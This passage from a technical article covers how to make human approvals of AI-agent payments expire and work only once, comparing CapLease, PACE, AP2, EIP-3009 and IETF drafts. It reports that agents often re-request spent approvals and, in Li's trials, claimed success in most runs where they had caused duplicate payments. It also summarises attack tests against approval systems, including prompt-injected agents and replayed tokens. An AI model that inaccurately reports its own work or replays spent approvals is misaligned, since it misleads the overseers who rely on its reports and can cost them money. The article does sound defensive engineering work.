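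However, an unlimited window would create a storage problem. If the gateway accepted any expiry date, an issuer could choose one ten years away, and the gateway would have to store the nonce until then. The mailing-list message *JWT compares client time with server time* quotes a rule from the login standard OpenID Connect that lets a server reject tokens issued too long ago, which limits how long it stores nonces. Thallapelly's maximum lifetime has the same effect.

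A nonce's deletion time should be the authorisation's expiry time plus the tolerance. A developer might instead delete each nonce 300 seconds after use, to match the authorisation's lifetime. In the example, if an authorisation were used immediately, its nonce would then be deleted 60 seconds before the gateway stopped accepting the authorisation, and a second payment could go through in that minute.

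Moving the clock backwards can cause the same failure. Suppose the gateway's clock jumps an hour ahead at 10:02:10. The gateway then treats the payment's authorisation as expired and deletes its nonce. When an administrator corrects the clock at 10:02:30, the authorisation is valid again for 30 seconds, with no record of its use. An attacker might cause such a jump deliberately. According to NCC Group's *time as an attack surface*, the designers of most time services aimed for accuracy and availability and gave little thought to an active adversary. Mitchell's solution is to use a separate clock that never goes backwards for security decisions. That clock also needs a limit on sudden forward jumps, because one bad reading could otherwise make every authorisation look expired.

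A gateway can also lose its record in a crash. Neuman requires a Kerberos server that has lost track of recent messages to reject all requests until the allowable clock difference has passed. For the busy gateway above, the equivalent pause would be an inconvenient seven minutes, but a gateway that resumed immediately might repeat any payment it had made in the last few minutes.

### Expiry and revocation

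An authorisation expires at a time fixed in advance, but it can be revoked sooner, for example because the approver has noticed a mistake. Anyone holding a signed authorisation can check its expiry offline, but has to ask somebody whether it has been revoked. Schrock states explicitly that a receipt can still pass verification offline after the approver's key has been revoked, and that a verifier must not treat missing status information as a pass.

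Thallapelly deliberately leaves out revocation. He argues that a short life and a single use achieve much the same result, without making every payment depend on a status service that might be slow or unavailable. This is convincing for a sixty-second authorisation checked by an outside bank. If an approver realises her mistake at 10:02:20, revoking the authorisation would not stop the payment, because the gateway paid at 10:02:05.

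The argument is weaker if the gateway does the checking. The gateway already has to read its consumption record before paying, so it can mark a cancelled authorisation there and refuse it with no extra lookup. Scheduled payments certainly need a way to cancel, since the approver may learn on Sunday that Monday's payment is wrong.

Short expiry also doesn't help with a stolen key. If a thief can unlock the approver's phone, every new approval he signs will have a fresh sixty-second window. The company has to remove the key from its list of approvers, and the gateway has to check that list before accepting an approval.

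### Slow approvers and long-running jobs

Suppose the approver is at lunch from 12:00 to 12:45. If requests expire after ten minutes and the agent asks again each time, she will return to five requests for the same payment. Such repetition encourages people to approve without reading. If the earlier requests still worked and she approved all five, each approval would produce a separate authorisation, and S-88 could receive 2,500.00 USD for one invoice.

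The remedy is to keep the request open for longer without extending the authorisation. A routine request could stay open for the whole working day and still produce an authorisation that lasts only sixty seconds. If the agent asks again, the gateway can identify the payment by its stable fingerprint and return the existing reference number. When the approver opens the request, the gateway should check that the invoice is still unpaid, then create a new card and challenge. Thallapelly warns that a value such as an exchange rate can go out of date while still matching what the approver signed, so the gateway also has to recheck such values before execution.

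Sometimes the agent is slow to use an approval, perhaps because its machine is asleep when the approval arrives. To avoid this delay, the gateway can execute the stored descriptor as soon as the approver signs, and keep the result until the agent reconnects. This works only if the approver knows that her signature will trigger the payment immediately.

Jobs that take longer than the sixty-second window need a different arrangement. An agent that has to build and test software for 25 minutes before deploying it should ask for approval after the tests, when the exact version is known. Asking later doesn't help with a batch of 300 payments that takes 50 minutes, because the execution itself is slow. In that case, the sixty seconds can limit when the batch starts, with a separate deadline for finishing, which the approver sees on the card.

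Kerberos offers a useful model for the time in between. Its renewable tickets are short-lived and can be renewed only up to a final limit, with each renewal lasting no longer than the previous ticket. A gateway could similarly renew a batch's permission every sixty seconds until 11:00, unless someone cancelled it, without changing the list of payments or allowing any of them twice. Kerberos also refuses to renew a ticket that has already expired. Under the same rule, a batch that crashed at 10:20 and restarted at noon would need a new approval for the remaining payments.

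## Making the authorisation usable only once

A sixty-second validity window still leaves time for many payments. If the authorisation that paid S-88 at 10:02:05 arrives again at 10:02:40, every field in it is still valid, including the nonce. The nonce can prevent a second payment only if the system keeps a record that it has been used.

### How long a nonce should be

Random nonces have to be long enough that two authorisations practically never share one. The arithmetic is the same as for shortened fingerprints. If a gateway issues *n* random nonces of *b* bits each, the chance that any two match is about

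```
n² / 2^(b+1)
```

as long as the result is small. For a billion 128-bit nonces this gives about 1.5 in 10^21. The busy gateway with 200 authorisations a second would take 58 days to issue that many. With 32-bit nonces, it would reach an even chance of a match, at about 77,000 nonces, in six and a half minutes.

If two legitimate authorisations happen to have the same nonce, the gateway finds the nonce already in its record and wrongly refuses the second payment, but it doesn't make any payment twice. If the busy gateway keeps 72,000 nonces at a time, 32-bit nonces would cause about one wrongful refusal every five minutes, and an operator might eventually turn the check off.

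A counter never repeats a value if all issuers share it and it never goes backwards. A random 128-bit value needs no such coordination, so it is usually easier to use.

### Checking and recording in one step

Suppose the gateway has two workers, and a network fault delivers the same authorisation to both:

```
10:02:05.000   worker 1 looks up the nonce and finds it unused
10:02:05.003   worker 2 looks up the nonce and finds it unused
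10:02:05.006   worker 1 records the nonce as used and pays
10:02:05.009   worker 2 records the nonce as used and pays
```

Each worker checked the record and updated it, but S-88 still receives 1,000.00 USD. The gap between the check and the update has to disappear. A database can do both in one statement:

```
UPDATE authorisations SET state = 'used'
WHERE id = '7f3c' AND state = 'unused'
```

The database applies changes to a row one after another. The first worker's statement changes one row, and the second worker's changes none, because the state is no longer "unused". A worker may pay only if its own statement changed a row. Programmers call this compare-and-set or compare-and-swap. If the gateway instead keeps a list of used nonces, requiring each nonce to be unique has the same effect, because the second insertion fails.

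In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) measured what happens without this step in a widely used agent framework that pauses a job for approval and resumes it when the answer arrives. When several processes delivered the same answer at about the same time, nearly all of them performed the approved action. Over 400 runs with one approval each, the action ran 2,628 times. When sixteen processes started together, it ran sixteen times in every run. When two machines shared one database, it ran twice in each of ten runs.

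Both databases in these tests support locking, but the framework read the approval and recorded its use in separate operations. It also didn't finish recording the use until the approved step was over, so a slow step left the approval reusable for longer. When the step took two seconds, four processes all ran it, even when their arrivals were spread over a second. The gateway therefore has to record the use before it pays. Khan's repair claims the approval in the shared database before anything runs. In every test of this repair, including those on two machines, one process succeeded and the others were refused. An earlier version kept a separate record in each process and made no difference.

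### When the record goes backwards or splits

Many agent frameworks save checkpoints so that an agent can return to an earlier point after an error. An agent restored to its state at 10:02:01 still has the authorisation for S-88 but doesn't remember using it. This is harmless if the gateway's consumption record is separate. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested an approval service that checked only signatures, and the service accepted a spent approval in both of two attempts. A service that kept its own record refused every attempt. Two attempts is a tiny sample, but the result is unsurprising.

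In another of their tests, an agent restored after making a payment paid again in all ten trials, compared with none of ten trials without a restoration. The simulated bank checked for repeated reference numbers, but the model generated a new one each time. The gateway should therefore generate any identifier that it or the bank will use to recognise a repeat.

The gateway can also lose part of its own record when an administrator restores a backup. Restoring one from 10:00, for example, erases the record of the 10:02:05 payment. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report about a secrets-management product in which a single-use token reappeared after someone restored a snapshot. For authorisations that last a minute, the gateway can pause as it would after a crash. A pause doesn't help with longer-lasting authorisations, such as one for a payment approved on Friday for Monday. For those, the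 gateway can put a restoration number in every authorisation, keep the current number somewhere outside the backup, and raise it after each restoration. Older authorisations then stop working, and staff can compare the pending payments with the bank statement before anybody approves them again.

If gateway servers keep separate records, two of them can accept the same authorisation, just as two separate services could. One shared database, or one server for each authorisation, prevents both problems. If the main database confirms a claim but fails before copying it to the standby, the standby takes over with no record of the payment. To prevent this, the main database should confirm a claim only after the standby has stored it too. A server that can't reach the shared record must refuse the request, even though this delays legitimate payments.

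### A new token for an old approval

A perfect record of used tokens still leaves semantic replay, in which the agent repeats an approved action under a new token. In the running payment it could happen like this:

```
10:02:05   gateway uses token z1 and the bank pays S-88
10:02:06   the bank's confirmation gets lost
10:02:35   agent stops waiting and requests the payment again
10:02:36   issuer finds the approval from 10:02:00 and issues token z2
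10:02:37   gateway finds z2 unused and the bank pays S-88 again
```

The gateway used each token once, so its record contains no error. The issuer made the mistake at 10:02:36, when it created a second token from a single approval. An issuer that counts tokens can't prevent this, because z2 is a new token.

Xu and colleagues found that agents made such repeat requests at an overall rate of between 36% and 44% in each of the three model families, so the behaviour isn't limited to one vendor's models. An issuer that tracked only token identifiers granted a new token for all 4,036 repeat requests.

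### CapLease: counting uses of the approval

CapLease, the system that Xu and colleagues published in August 2026, counts how often the gateway uses the approval, however many tokens represent it. It defines an authorisation as

```
α = (σ, e_u, b)
```

- σ is the *action identity*, which stays the same when the session or the executor changes. For the running payment, a stable fingerprint of the descriptor, together with the company's identity, does this job.
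- e_u is the *confirmation event*, a stable identifier for one decision by the approver, tied to the action she saw. Here it identifies her yes at 10:02:00.
- b is the *budget*, the number of times the action may run. Here it is 1.

The payment then goes through these steps:

1. *Issue.* The ledger stores the authorisation with its validity period, its execution context and a record identifier, ν. It allows only one record for each pair of σ and e_u. When the agent asks again at 10:02:35, the issuer finds the existing record instead of creating another.
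2. *Prepare.* A compare-and-set moves the record from *Issued* to *Prepared*. The ledger also computes a key, k = H(ν ‖ j ‖ tool), where H is a hash function and j is the number of this use within the budget. The same use always gives the same key.
3. *Call.* The gateway sends the payment to the bank with k attached.
4. *Commit.* The bank returns a receipt containing k. The ledger checks it and moves the record to *Committed*.

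If the gateway crashes after step 2, it finds the record in the Prepared state when it restarts and sends the same payment with the same k. The authorisation can be revoked only while it is still Issued. Because revocation and preparation change the same record, only one of them can succeed.

The main proposition in the paper is a chain of inequalities:

```
N_effect  ≤  N_admit  ≤  N_issue  ≤  b
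```

The ledger never makes more uses available than the budget allows, because each approval of an action has only one record. It never admits more uses than it has made available, because only one request can prepare each use. The bank never makes more payments than the ledger admits, because all retries of one use have the same key.

The first two limits hold only under several assumptions. Equivalent calls must produce the same σ, and the system's information about its tools must be correct. If the approver's phone resends her answer, the resent answer must have the same e_u, or one decision would count as two. Identities and signed authorisations must be impossible to forge. The ledger must be durable, never return to an earlier state and behave as a single copy, which a careless restoration or failover would violate. The limit on payments also requires the bank to make no more than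 one payment for each key.

### How CapLease compares with an ordinary ledger

Xu and colleagues compared several controls on 282 workflows. Each workflow contained an unauthorised first action, a change to the approved details, a request for a new token, and a second use of the old one. The table gives the share of attempts that got through.

| Control | Unauthorised first action | Changed details | New token, same approval | Same token twice |
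|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Authority check only | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Consumption control only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SUDP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Authority check and CapLease | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Server ledger | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Three other published systems, which check whether an agent has authority for an action, let through between 1.1% and 11% of unauthorised first actions and all of the repeats. A company needs both an authority check and a consumption record, because the record counts the uses of an approval even if nobody should have given it.

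The result for SUDP, the custodian protocol, overstates its weakness because the test allowed a single confirmation to produce a second grant. In the protocol's normal flow, a second grant needs another passkey signature, so the approver would at least see the second request, but she might well approve it if she thought the first payment had failed.

The researchers also killed and restarted processes on 12,000 schedules covering twelve points of failure. No spent approval became usable again, and no action took effect twice, as long as the receiving service honoured the key. Further tests with budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10 produced no overspending in 7,896 cases, and all 1,128 legitimate budgets remained fully usable. Issuing, preparing and committing took 0.92 milliseconds on average. With eight workers, the system handled 4,650 operations a second, about 23 times the load of the busy gateway.

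An ordinary server ledger did as well as CapLease in every replay and recovery test that the researchers ran on both. The ledger stored the same records and made the same state changes, but it gave the executor only a reference to the record, while CapLease gives it a signed copy. The signed copy added no protection against replay, though it can be useful when a separate component needs to inspect the limits of an authorisation for itself. A company that runs its own gateway can get the same protection from a uniqueness rule and a conditional update in a database it already has.

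Both designs used SQLite, a database stored in a single file. The tests are therefore good evidence that the protocol's logic works, but they don't cover a ledger copied across several servers.

### Getting the bank to pay only once

The gateway's ledger and the bank's accounts are in separate databases, and normally no single transaction can cover both. If the gateway crashes while it waits for the bank's reply, the ledger shows Prepared whether or not the bank has paid. Sending the payment again risks paying twice, and giving up risks not paying at all. When Xu and colleagues connected CapLease to a service that ignored its keys, duplicate effects occurred.

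The key k solves this if the bank treats it as an *idempotency key*. The bank stores k with the result of the payment. If a request with the same k arrives later, the bank returns the stored result and moves no money. It should reject a request with the same k but a different amount or payee.

The bank needs to store the key in the same transaction as the payment. In the design described in *When AI Agents Commit* (2026), a duplicate that arrives during the first attempt waits for it to finish. If the first attempt succeeded, the duplicate gets the first attempt's receipt, and if it failed, the duplicate may run. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a system that completed the key's entry in a separate transaction. Its developers inferred from the code that a lost confirmation from the database would release the key, and a retry could then record the same call twice. Moving the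 entry into the main transaction prevents this and requires one more database statement.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) gives the best evidence on how much keys help. Li ran 25,930 trials with nine models and six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. After a lost acknowledgement, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of trials. This is far below Xu and colleagues' figure of 58.0% for repeat requests, but the two are not directly comparable because Li counted completed duplicates, told the agents to do everything exactly once, and usually gave them a way to look up what had happened.

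Searching for the payment before retrying doesn't prevent a duplicate if the first request is still in transit. The agent finds nothing and sends another request, and both go through. The same six models duplicated the action in 56% of these trials. The rate was 74% when the network delivered one request twice, because the agent saw no error and had no reason to check.

Li then changed the services so that every action that could cause a duplicate accepted an idempotency key. Agents attached a key in 98% of trials without help, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it on the retry. In the trials with a delayed request, none of the 432 retries that kept the original key caused a duplicate. So it is safer for the gateway to attach the key and prevent the agent from changing it.

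How the gateway generates the key also matters. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes using a hash of the agent's identifier, the type of action, its contents and a block of time as the key. With ten-minute blocks, a payment at 10:02 and its retry at 10:11 would have different keys, so the bank would pay twice. Two identical payments that the company intended to make at 10:02 and 10:05 would have the same key, so the bank would make only one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives a better rule, using the same key for every attempt at a piece of work and a new key for new work. CapLease follows this rule by deriving k from the approval's record.

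A service may delete even a good key after a day or so. A gateway that has been down for longer should check what happened to a payment before sending it again.

### When the service has no idempotency keys

Many services ignore keys or don't accept them. The gateway can then look for the payment before sending it again, but an empty result is hard to interpret. As *RetryBench* (2026) points out, the first attempt may have failed, may still be running, or may have succeeded without showing up yet.

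Li proves that checking cannot solve this if there is no known limit on how long a request may take. In one case, the network has lost the payment request. In another, the request is slow and will reach the bank after a delay δ. Until it arrives, the gateway cannot tell the two cases apart. To guarantee that the invoice is paid in the first case, the gateway must resend the request by some time T. If δ is longer than T plus any lag in the bank's records, the gateway will also resend in the second case, and the bank will pay twice.

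A guaranteed limit on delays makes waiting practical. If the bank promises to carry out or discard every request within 90 seconds, the gateway can wait two minutes and then check whether the request took effect. In Li's trials with a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting for two minutes gave exactly one effect 99% of the time. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting for an hour gave exactly one effect only 84% of the time, and the average trial took 50 simulated minutes. Keys that software attached automatically gave exactly one effect 94% of the time, and the average trial took 1.5 minutes.

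Sometimes the gateway can choose an operation that is safe to repeat. "Set the status of order 12 to cancelled" has the same result however often it runs. A payment service might also accept the instruction "pay invoice 1047 if it is still unpaid", which is safe to repeat if the service checks and pays in one step.

Otherwise the gateway has to decide what to do with the authorisation. *Agent libOS* (2026) distinguishes three situations after a crash:

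| What the gateway's records show | What happens to the authorisation |
|---|---|
| No stored intention to act | Remains unused, because the gateway sent nothing |
| A stored intention, with proof that sending never began | Becomes available again |
| Sending may have begun | Stays spent, with the outcome recorded as unknown |

A timeout belongs in the last row. *When AI Agents Commit* applies the same rule and never releases a reservation because of a timeout or a missing receipt. Invoice 1047 may therefore stay unpaid until somebody checks the bank statement. For payments this seems the right compromise, since the company can easily pay a late invoice but may struggle to recover a duplicate payment. The gateway can make the check easier by including its own reference in the text of each payment.

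Li's results support asking a person. When a service offered no way to look up an action, the strong models turned to a human operator in 87% of trials in which the action had partly or fully taken effect, and duplicated it in 13%. When they could look it up, they duplicated it in about 30%, because they trusted searches that couldn't show a request still on its way. Developers should also turn off automatic retries in the software that connects the gateway to such a service, because in Li's trials these retries reduced the share of tasks completed exactly once from 72% to 50%. The bank statement is a more reliable check than the agent's own report, because agents reported success in 90% of the trials in which they had caused a duplicate.

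### One-shot certificates in PACE

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, published in October, propose another way to spend a permission once. PACE checks each tool call immediately before it runs. For systems spread over several machines, the paper specifies the following protocol:

1. A verifier checks a certificate for the proposed call. The certificate must have the next number in a sequence, so the verifier can't accept the same one twice.
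2. The verifier reserves the system for this call and issues a token. The token is a MAC over the attempt's identifier, the sequence number, the current versions of the state and policy, and hashes of the proposal and any restrictions on it.
3. The executor checks that nothing has changed and spends the token with a compare-and-swap.
4. It writes a dispatch record to permanent storage, and only then sends the call.

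If there is no dispatch record after a crash, the executor cannot have sent anything, so it can safely cancel the attempt. If there is a dispatch record but no result, the outcome is unknown. The paper describes this guarantee as "one-shot token use, not exactly-once delivery without adapter support". An adapter connects PACE to an outside service, so PACE depends on the receiving service just as CapLease does.

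The reservation in step 2 applies to the whole system, so no other call that PACE controls can start until the current one finishes. This prevents another agent from changing the relevant data between the check and the action. But if each call to the bank takes two seconds, the gateway can make only 30 payments a minute. CapLease reserves each authorisation separately, so unrelated payments can run at the same time.

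CapLease also has stronger evidence for single use. Li and colleagues prove that the executor accepts each token at most once, assuming secure cryptography and storage that never reverts to an earlier state. They tested PACE on eight sets of agent attacks, but the tested version ran in a single process and didn't include this protocol. PACE's good results therefore don't show how well the one-shot tokens work in practice.

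### When the user wants to pay twice

Blocking repeats must not stop a company from making the same payment twice on purpose. Most apparent repeats differ somewhere in the descriptor. A second order from S-88 at the same price has a different invoice number, so it has a different action identity. Real repeats also occur, such as when the company pays a 1,000.00 USD invoice in two equal instalments.

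If the approver knows this in advance, she can approve a budget of two. CapLease then gives each use a different value of j and therefore a different key, so the bank makes both payments. A retry of the first instalment keeps the first key. However, a repeated request can be ambiguous. If the bank pays the first instalment and the gateway commits it, but the agent never receives the result, the agent may ask again. The gateway could treat this as a request for the second instalment and pay it a month early. Adding "instalment 1 of 2" or a due date to the descriptor avoids this by making the instalments separate actions, each with a budget of one.

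If a second payment is needed later, the approver has to confirm again, which creates a new e_u and therefore a new record. Semantic replay can get past CapLease at this point, because an agent that has lost the bank's confirmation may ask the approver again and she may agree. The gateway can search its ledger for the same action identity and show "500.00 USD already paid to S-88 for invoice 1047 at 10:02:05" at the top of the card. If the outcome of the first payment is still unknown, the gateway should resolve it before letting her approve another.

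## Choosing among existing formats

A company can often take these bindings from a published format instead of inventing its own. Most of the formats below tie an approval to the exact details of an action. They differ more in who keeps the record of used approvals and in what an outsider can verify afterwards.

### AP2: two mandates for each purchase

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 for purchases that agents make from merchants. In April 2026 it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026). The current version, 0.2, came out at the same time and added support for purchases made while the user is away. A FIDO working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is developing specifications based partly on AP2, so the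 details may change.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably stop a model from following injected instructions, so it treats every language model as a potential attacker. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the user's approval screen, called the *trusted surface*, must run without a language model.

Each purchase needs two authorisations, which AP2 calls *mandates*. The *checkout mandate* tells the merchant what the user has agreed to buy. The *payment mandate* tells the payment companies how much to pay, to whom and from which card or account. Suppose S-88 supports AP2 and the company pays invoice 1047 by card:

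1. S-88 signs a checkout that lists the goods and the total of 500.00 USD.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and sends them to the trusted surface.
3. The approver reads them and agrees, and the trusted surface signs both.
4. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment mandate and releases a payment token for this purchase.
5. S-88 checks the checkout mandate against its latest version of the checkout and uses the token to take the payment.

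The payment mandate would contain:

```
vct:                 mandate.payment.1
transaction_id:      hash of the checkout that S-88 signed
payee:               id "S-88", name "Harlow Paper"
payment_amount:      50000 USD cents
payment_instrument:  the company's card
iat, exp:            1796119320, 1796119380
```

The hash covers the encoded text exactly as S-88 signed it, so AP2 doesn't need a canonical form for the checkout. This avoids disagreements about how to write a number. However, the parties have to keep the original text in case of a dispute. If S-88 signs the same order again, the hash will normally differ, so it can't be used to recognise a repeated order.

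| Document | Signer | What the signature covers |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Merchant | The goods, prices and total |
| Closed checkout mandate | User, or the agent under an open mandate | The merchant's signed checkout |
| Closed payment mandate | User, or the agent under an open mandate | Amount, payee, payment instrument and the hash of the same checkout |
| Open mandates | User | The limits on a future purchase and the agent's public key |
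| Receipts | Merchant for the checkout, payment processor for the payment | The outcome and the hash of the mandate |

UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, which explains how to use AP2 within a wider shopping standard, requires the checkout mandate to contain the merchant's signature as well as the order. Neither side can then substitute another version of the order without invalidating a signature.

In AP2, the "user" signature can come from the agent's provider instead of from a key the user holds, once the provider's own trusted surface has obtained the user's consent. An outsider can then verify only that the provider vouched for the approval. The provider must prevent the agent from using this signing key, because otherwise the agent could approve its own purchases.

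#### Closed and open mandates

A *closed* mandate covers one finished checkout. An *open* mandate sets limits on a purchase the agent hasn't found yet. The limits can cover merchants, items, quantities, amounts, payment instruments, dates, the number of repeats and a total budget. When the agent finds a purchase within those limits, it signs closed mandates with its own key and presents them with the open ones.

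In the documentation's example, the user allows the purchase of one pair of sneakers from one merchant for up to 200.00 USD, within an hour. Thirteen seconds later, the agent signs a payment mandate for 199.00 USD. This closed mandate contains a hash that ties it to the user's open mandate, and it names the credential provider as its audience. The provider checks the purchase against every limit and must refuse if there is any limit it doesn't recognise. A merchant that can't evaluate a limit can return an error that brings the user back to approve the finished checkout.

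An open mandate is a weaker approval because the user never sees the final order. An agent misled by a false product page can still choose the worst offer the mandate allows. The user should therefore set limits under which even that offer would be acceptable.

AP2 is also less strict about single use than about the contents of a purchase. After presenting an open mandate, the agent must not present another until it has a receipt rejecting the first attempt. Ordinary code in the agent's software has to enforce this rule, for example by checking each closed mandate before signing it. The payment companies AP2 describes are allowed to reject overlapping mandates but don't have to. If an attacker takes over the agent's machine and its signing key, the rule no longer offers protection. A company using open mandates should therefore choose a credential provider that keeps its own record of which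 mandates have been used.

The expiry time also needs attention because it is optional in both kinds of mandate, although AP2 recommends giving an open mandate the shortest lifetime that lets the agent finish its task.

#### Gaps in the sample display and in budgets

Five of the twelve attacks that Kodathala and colleagues devised were relevant to AP2. Version 0.2 stopped attempts to disguise the amount, divert the payment to another payee or stretch a mandate's limits. The other two attacks exposed gaps outside the signed mandates.

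One gap is that the sample approval card displays a name, while the signed value is an identifier. The card also doesn't limit the name's length or reveal invisible characters. A company that builds its own trusted surface can fix these problems without changing the protocol.

The other gap is in enforcing cumulative budgets. Suppose an open mandate has a budget of 800.00 USD, and the agent pays 500.00 to S-88 and then 320.00 to S-91. Each payment is within the budget, but together they exceed it by 20.00. AP2 requires the verifier to add up earlier payments, but the reference code does this only if the developer stores the running total and passes it in. Without that total, both payments go through. The developer also has to check and update the total in one step.

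The units also need testing. AP2 gives payment amounts in cents, so 199.00 USD is 19900, but its example budget is written as 1000.00. A verifier that compared the two directly would treat the budget as 10 USD. If a developer entered 100000 to compensate, a provider that read budgets in dollars would allow 100,000 USD.

### EIP-3009 token transfers and x402

EIP-3009 is a proposed standard for transferring tokens on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. USDC, a widely used digital dollar, supports it. The payer signs a short message, which someone else can submit to the token's *contract*, the program on the blockchain that records the balances.

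If the company and S-88 both had wallets, the running payment would be:

```
from:         the company's wallet address
to:           S-88's wallet address
value:        500000000      (500.00 with six decimal places)
validAfter:   1796119319     (10:01:59)
validBefore:  1796119380     (10:03:00)
nonce:        32 random bytes
```

The payment is valid only when the block's timestamp is later than `validAfter` and earlier than `validBefore`, so it becomes valid at 10:02:00. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, so the sixty-second window covers only about five blocks and may need to be longer when the network is busy.

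The signature also covers the contract's address and the blockchain's ID, so nobody can use the message with another token or on another chain. It doesn't cover the invoice number, which the gateway has to keep in its own records.

The contract keeps the consumption record, which lists every nonce each payer has used. It records the nonce and moves the money in a single transaction, so if either step fails, neither happens. The record and the payment therefore can't disagree after a crash, as a separate ledger and bank can. The gateway can look up the nonce to see whether the payment took place. If the nonce is still unused after `validBefore`, and the network has settled the blocks up to that time, the payment can never happen and the gateway can safely issue another authorisation. An ordinary bank interface often has no such limit on how late a request may arrive.

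A fresh random nonce would still allow semantic replay, because the contract would treat a newly signed message as a new payment. The gateway can prevent this by deriving the nonce from the approval's secret record identifier and using the same nonce for every retry. If the first message has already moved the money, the contract will reject the second.

x402, a payment protocol introduced by Coinbase, uses these transfers to sell access to web services. A service answers a request with the HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required", and its terms. The client signs a transfer and repeats the request with the signed message attached. An intermediary called a *facilitator* can then check the message, submit it to the contract and pay the network fee. AP2 includes a sample that uses x402 for a purchase made while the user is away. The EIP-3009 signature fixes the payee and the price, but not the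 web page or data that the client is buying.

#### Why only the payee may submit some transfers

With the ordinary function, `transferWithAuthorization`, anyone who has the signed message can submit it. A thief can't change the payee or the amount, but can cause trouble when the payee is a contract that does something when it receives the money.

Suppose S-88 uses a contract that collects the payment and marks invoice 1047 as paid in the same transaction. Transactions usually wait in public before the network processes them, so an observer could copy the company's signed message and submit it directly to the token contract first. S-88 would receive the money, but its contract's transaction would fail because the nonce had already been used, and the invoice would not be marked as paid.

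EIP-3009 therefore has a variant, `receiveWithAuthorization`, that works only if the payee submits it. Its signed message has a different type name, so an observer can't use that message with the ordinary function. An x402 facilitator isn't the payee, so it needs the ordinary function.

With either function, the signature proves only that somebody used the wallet's key. An agent that holds that key can pay any amount to anyone, so the key belongs with the approver or the gateway.

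### Microsoft's ADR 0030

Architecture Decision Record (ADR) 0030 specifies the approval protocol in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. The protocol ties each approval to a digest of the whole action and lets each approval work only once. Where the protocol requires a human decision, a language model's advice doesn't count as one.

Kodathala and colleagues found six of their attacks relevant to this design. It stopped four completely, including the addition of recipients in an unexpected field. The results were partial for the other two, which were the mismatch in decimal numbers between programming languages and floods of requests. The toolkit accepted 50 pending requests and has no rate limits of its own, so a developer has to add them in the surrounding software.

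None of the twelve attacks tested how long an approval lasts, whether a different agent can present it, or whether an outsider can verify it. A company that needs those properties should test them in the version it intends to install.

### Three Internet-Drafts

The three August 2026 proposals for EP authorisation receipts, OASNT tokens and the NOA action digest are all individual submissions to the IETF, which standardises many internet protocols. Anyone may submit a draft. The filename of an individual submission has the author's surname after "draft-", where a draft adopted by a working group has "ietf". The IETF Datatracker, its public document register, lists Schrock's draft as expiring on 17 February 2027. The other two also lapse by mid-February unless their authors renew them. The IETF warns against citing such drafts as anything but work in progress, so a company that adopts one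 should record the revision number and expect changes.

#### EP authorisation receipts

Schrock's format is for companies that may later have to show who approved an action, whether to an auditor or to a business partner. It hashes the canonical JSON of the action and puts the hash into a separate record for each approver. Each record also names the agent, the approver and the service that will act on the approval, and contains the validity window, a nonce of at least 128 bits and a hash of the policy in force. The approver signs the record with a key that the operator of the approval system doesn't have. If the company changes its policy, a signature given under the old version no longer counts.

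The agent that proposes an action can't approve it, and a policy may require several approvers. If it does, every approver's record must also contain the same random value, issued for that attempt alone by the service or a component it trusts. Suppose a wire transfer needs two signatures. One manager signs on Monday, but the company abandons the attempt. On Tuesday another manager signs a new request for the same transfer. Without the shared value, somebody could combine the two signatures and make it look as though both managers had agreed to the same request.

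The agent may also state why it asked for approval. It chooses from six reasons, such as the action's size or irreversibility, and can add up to 280 characters of free text. The approver's signature covers the stated reason but doesn't make it true. The free text carries the same risk as any other explanation an agent writes, and a cautious company would leave it out.

Before execution, the signatures are carried in an *authorisation bundle*. Afterwards, a *trust receipt* adds the consumption record and a proof that a published log contains the event. An auditor can check the receipt without contacting the company, but an offline check can't show that no other service has used the same approval. Ruling that out still requires a live consumption record shared by every service that can execute the action.

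Verification shows that a key registered under a certain name signed the action, but the company's directory has to connect that name to a real person.

#### OASNT

In Thallapelly's design, a key in the secure hardware of the approver's phone signs one hash of the action and another of the text on the screen. For the running payment, the text behind the action hash is:

```
pay|amount=500.00&currency=USD&from=A-12&invoice=1047&to=S-88
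```

The screen text lists the same details, one per line. The verifier rebuilds both from the action it is about to carry out and compares the hashes. It must refuse a token that has no hash of the screen text. A match shows which text the phone's software supplied for display, but not that the approver read it.

This format leaves little room for the familiar names and warnings that help people notice mistakes. The text contains only the type of action and its parameters, so a supplier's name such as "Harlow Paper" or a warning such as "First payment to this account" appears only if it is one of the parameters.

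A token may also contain a fingerprint of the web request, including its body, which would let the service detect a changed payee that an ordinary DPoP proof would miss. But the fingerprint includes the path and not the host, and no field in the token names the service meant to accept it. If the bank and a payment processor both recognised the approver's phone, the same token might work at both. Naming the service in the action's parameters prevents this.

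Thallapelly has the verifier record the nonce only after every other check has passed. Otherwise, an attacker could submit an altered copy of the token first. The copy would fail, but the verifier would record its nonce as used and then refuse the genuine token. SUDP, by contrast, marks its nonce as used even when a later check fails. A verifier that records the nonce last has to do so with a compare-and-set.

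The phone also reports whether its software appears intact, and the verifier must refuse unless the result is "clean". The phone makes this assessment itself, so malware controlling it might be able to falsify the result.

The same payment has unrelated hashes in OASNT and EP because the formats represent it differently. Schrock requires anyone comparing the two to use an agreed mapping and to treat a failed mapping as no match.

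#### The NOA action digest

Toraman's digest helps someone match an approval to a later event in another system, but it doesn't authorise anything. Its input includes the hash of the approval record, the action's parameters, and a single-use grant with its nonce. The gateway can put the resulting 32 bytes in a reference field that the other system stores without interpreting. The EIP-3009 nonce is also 32 bytes, so the digest fits in it.

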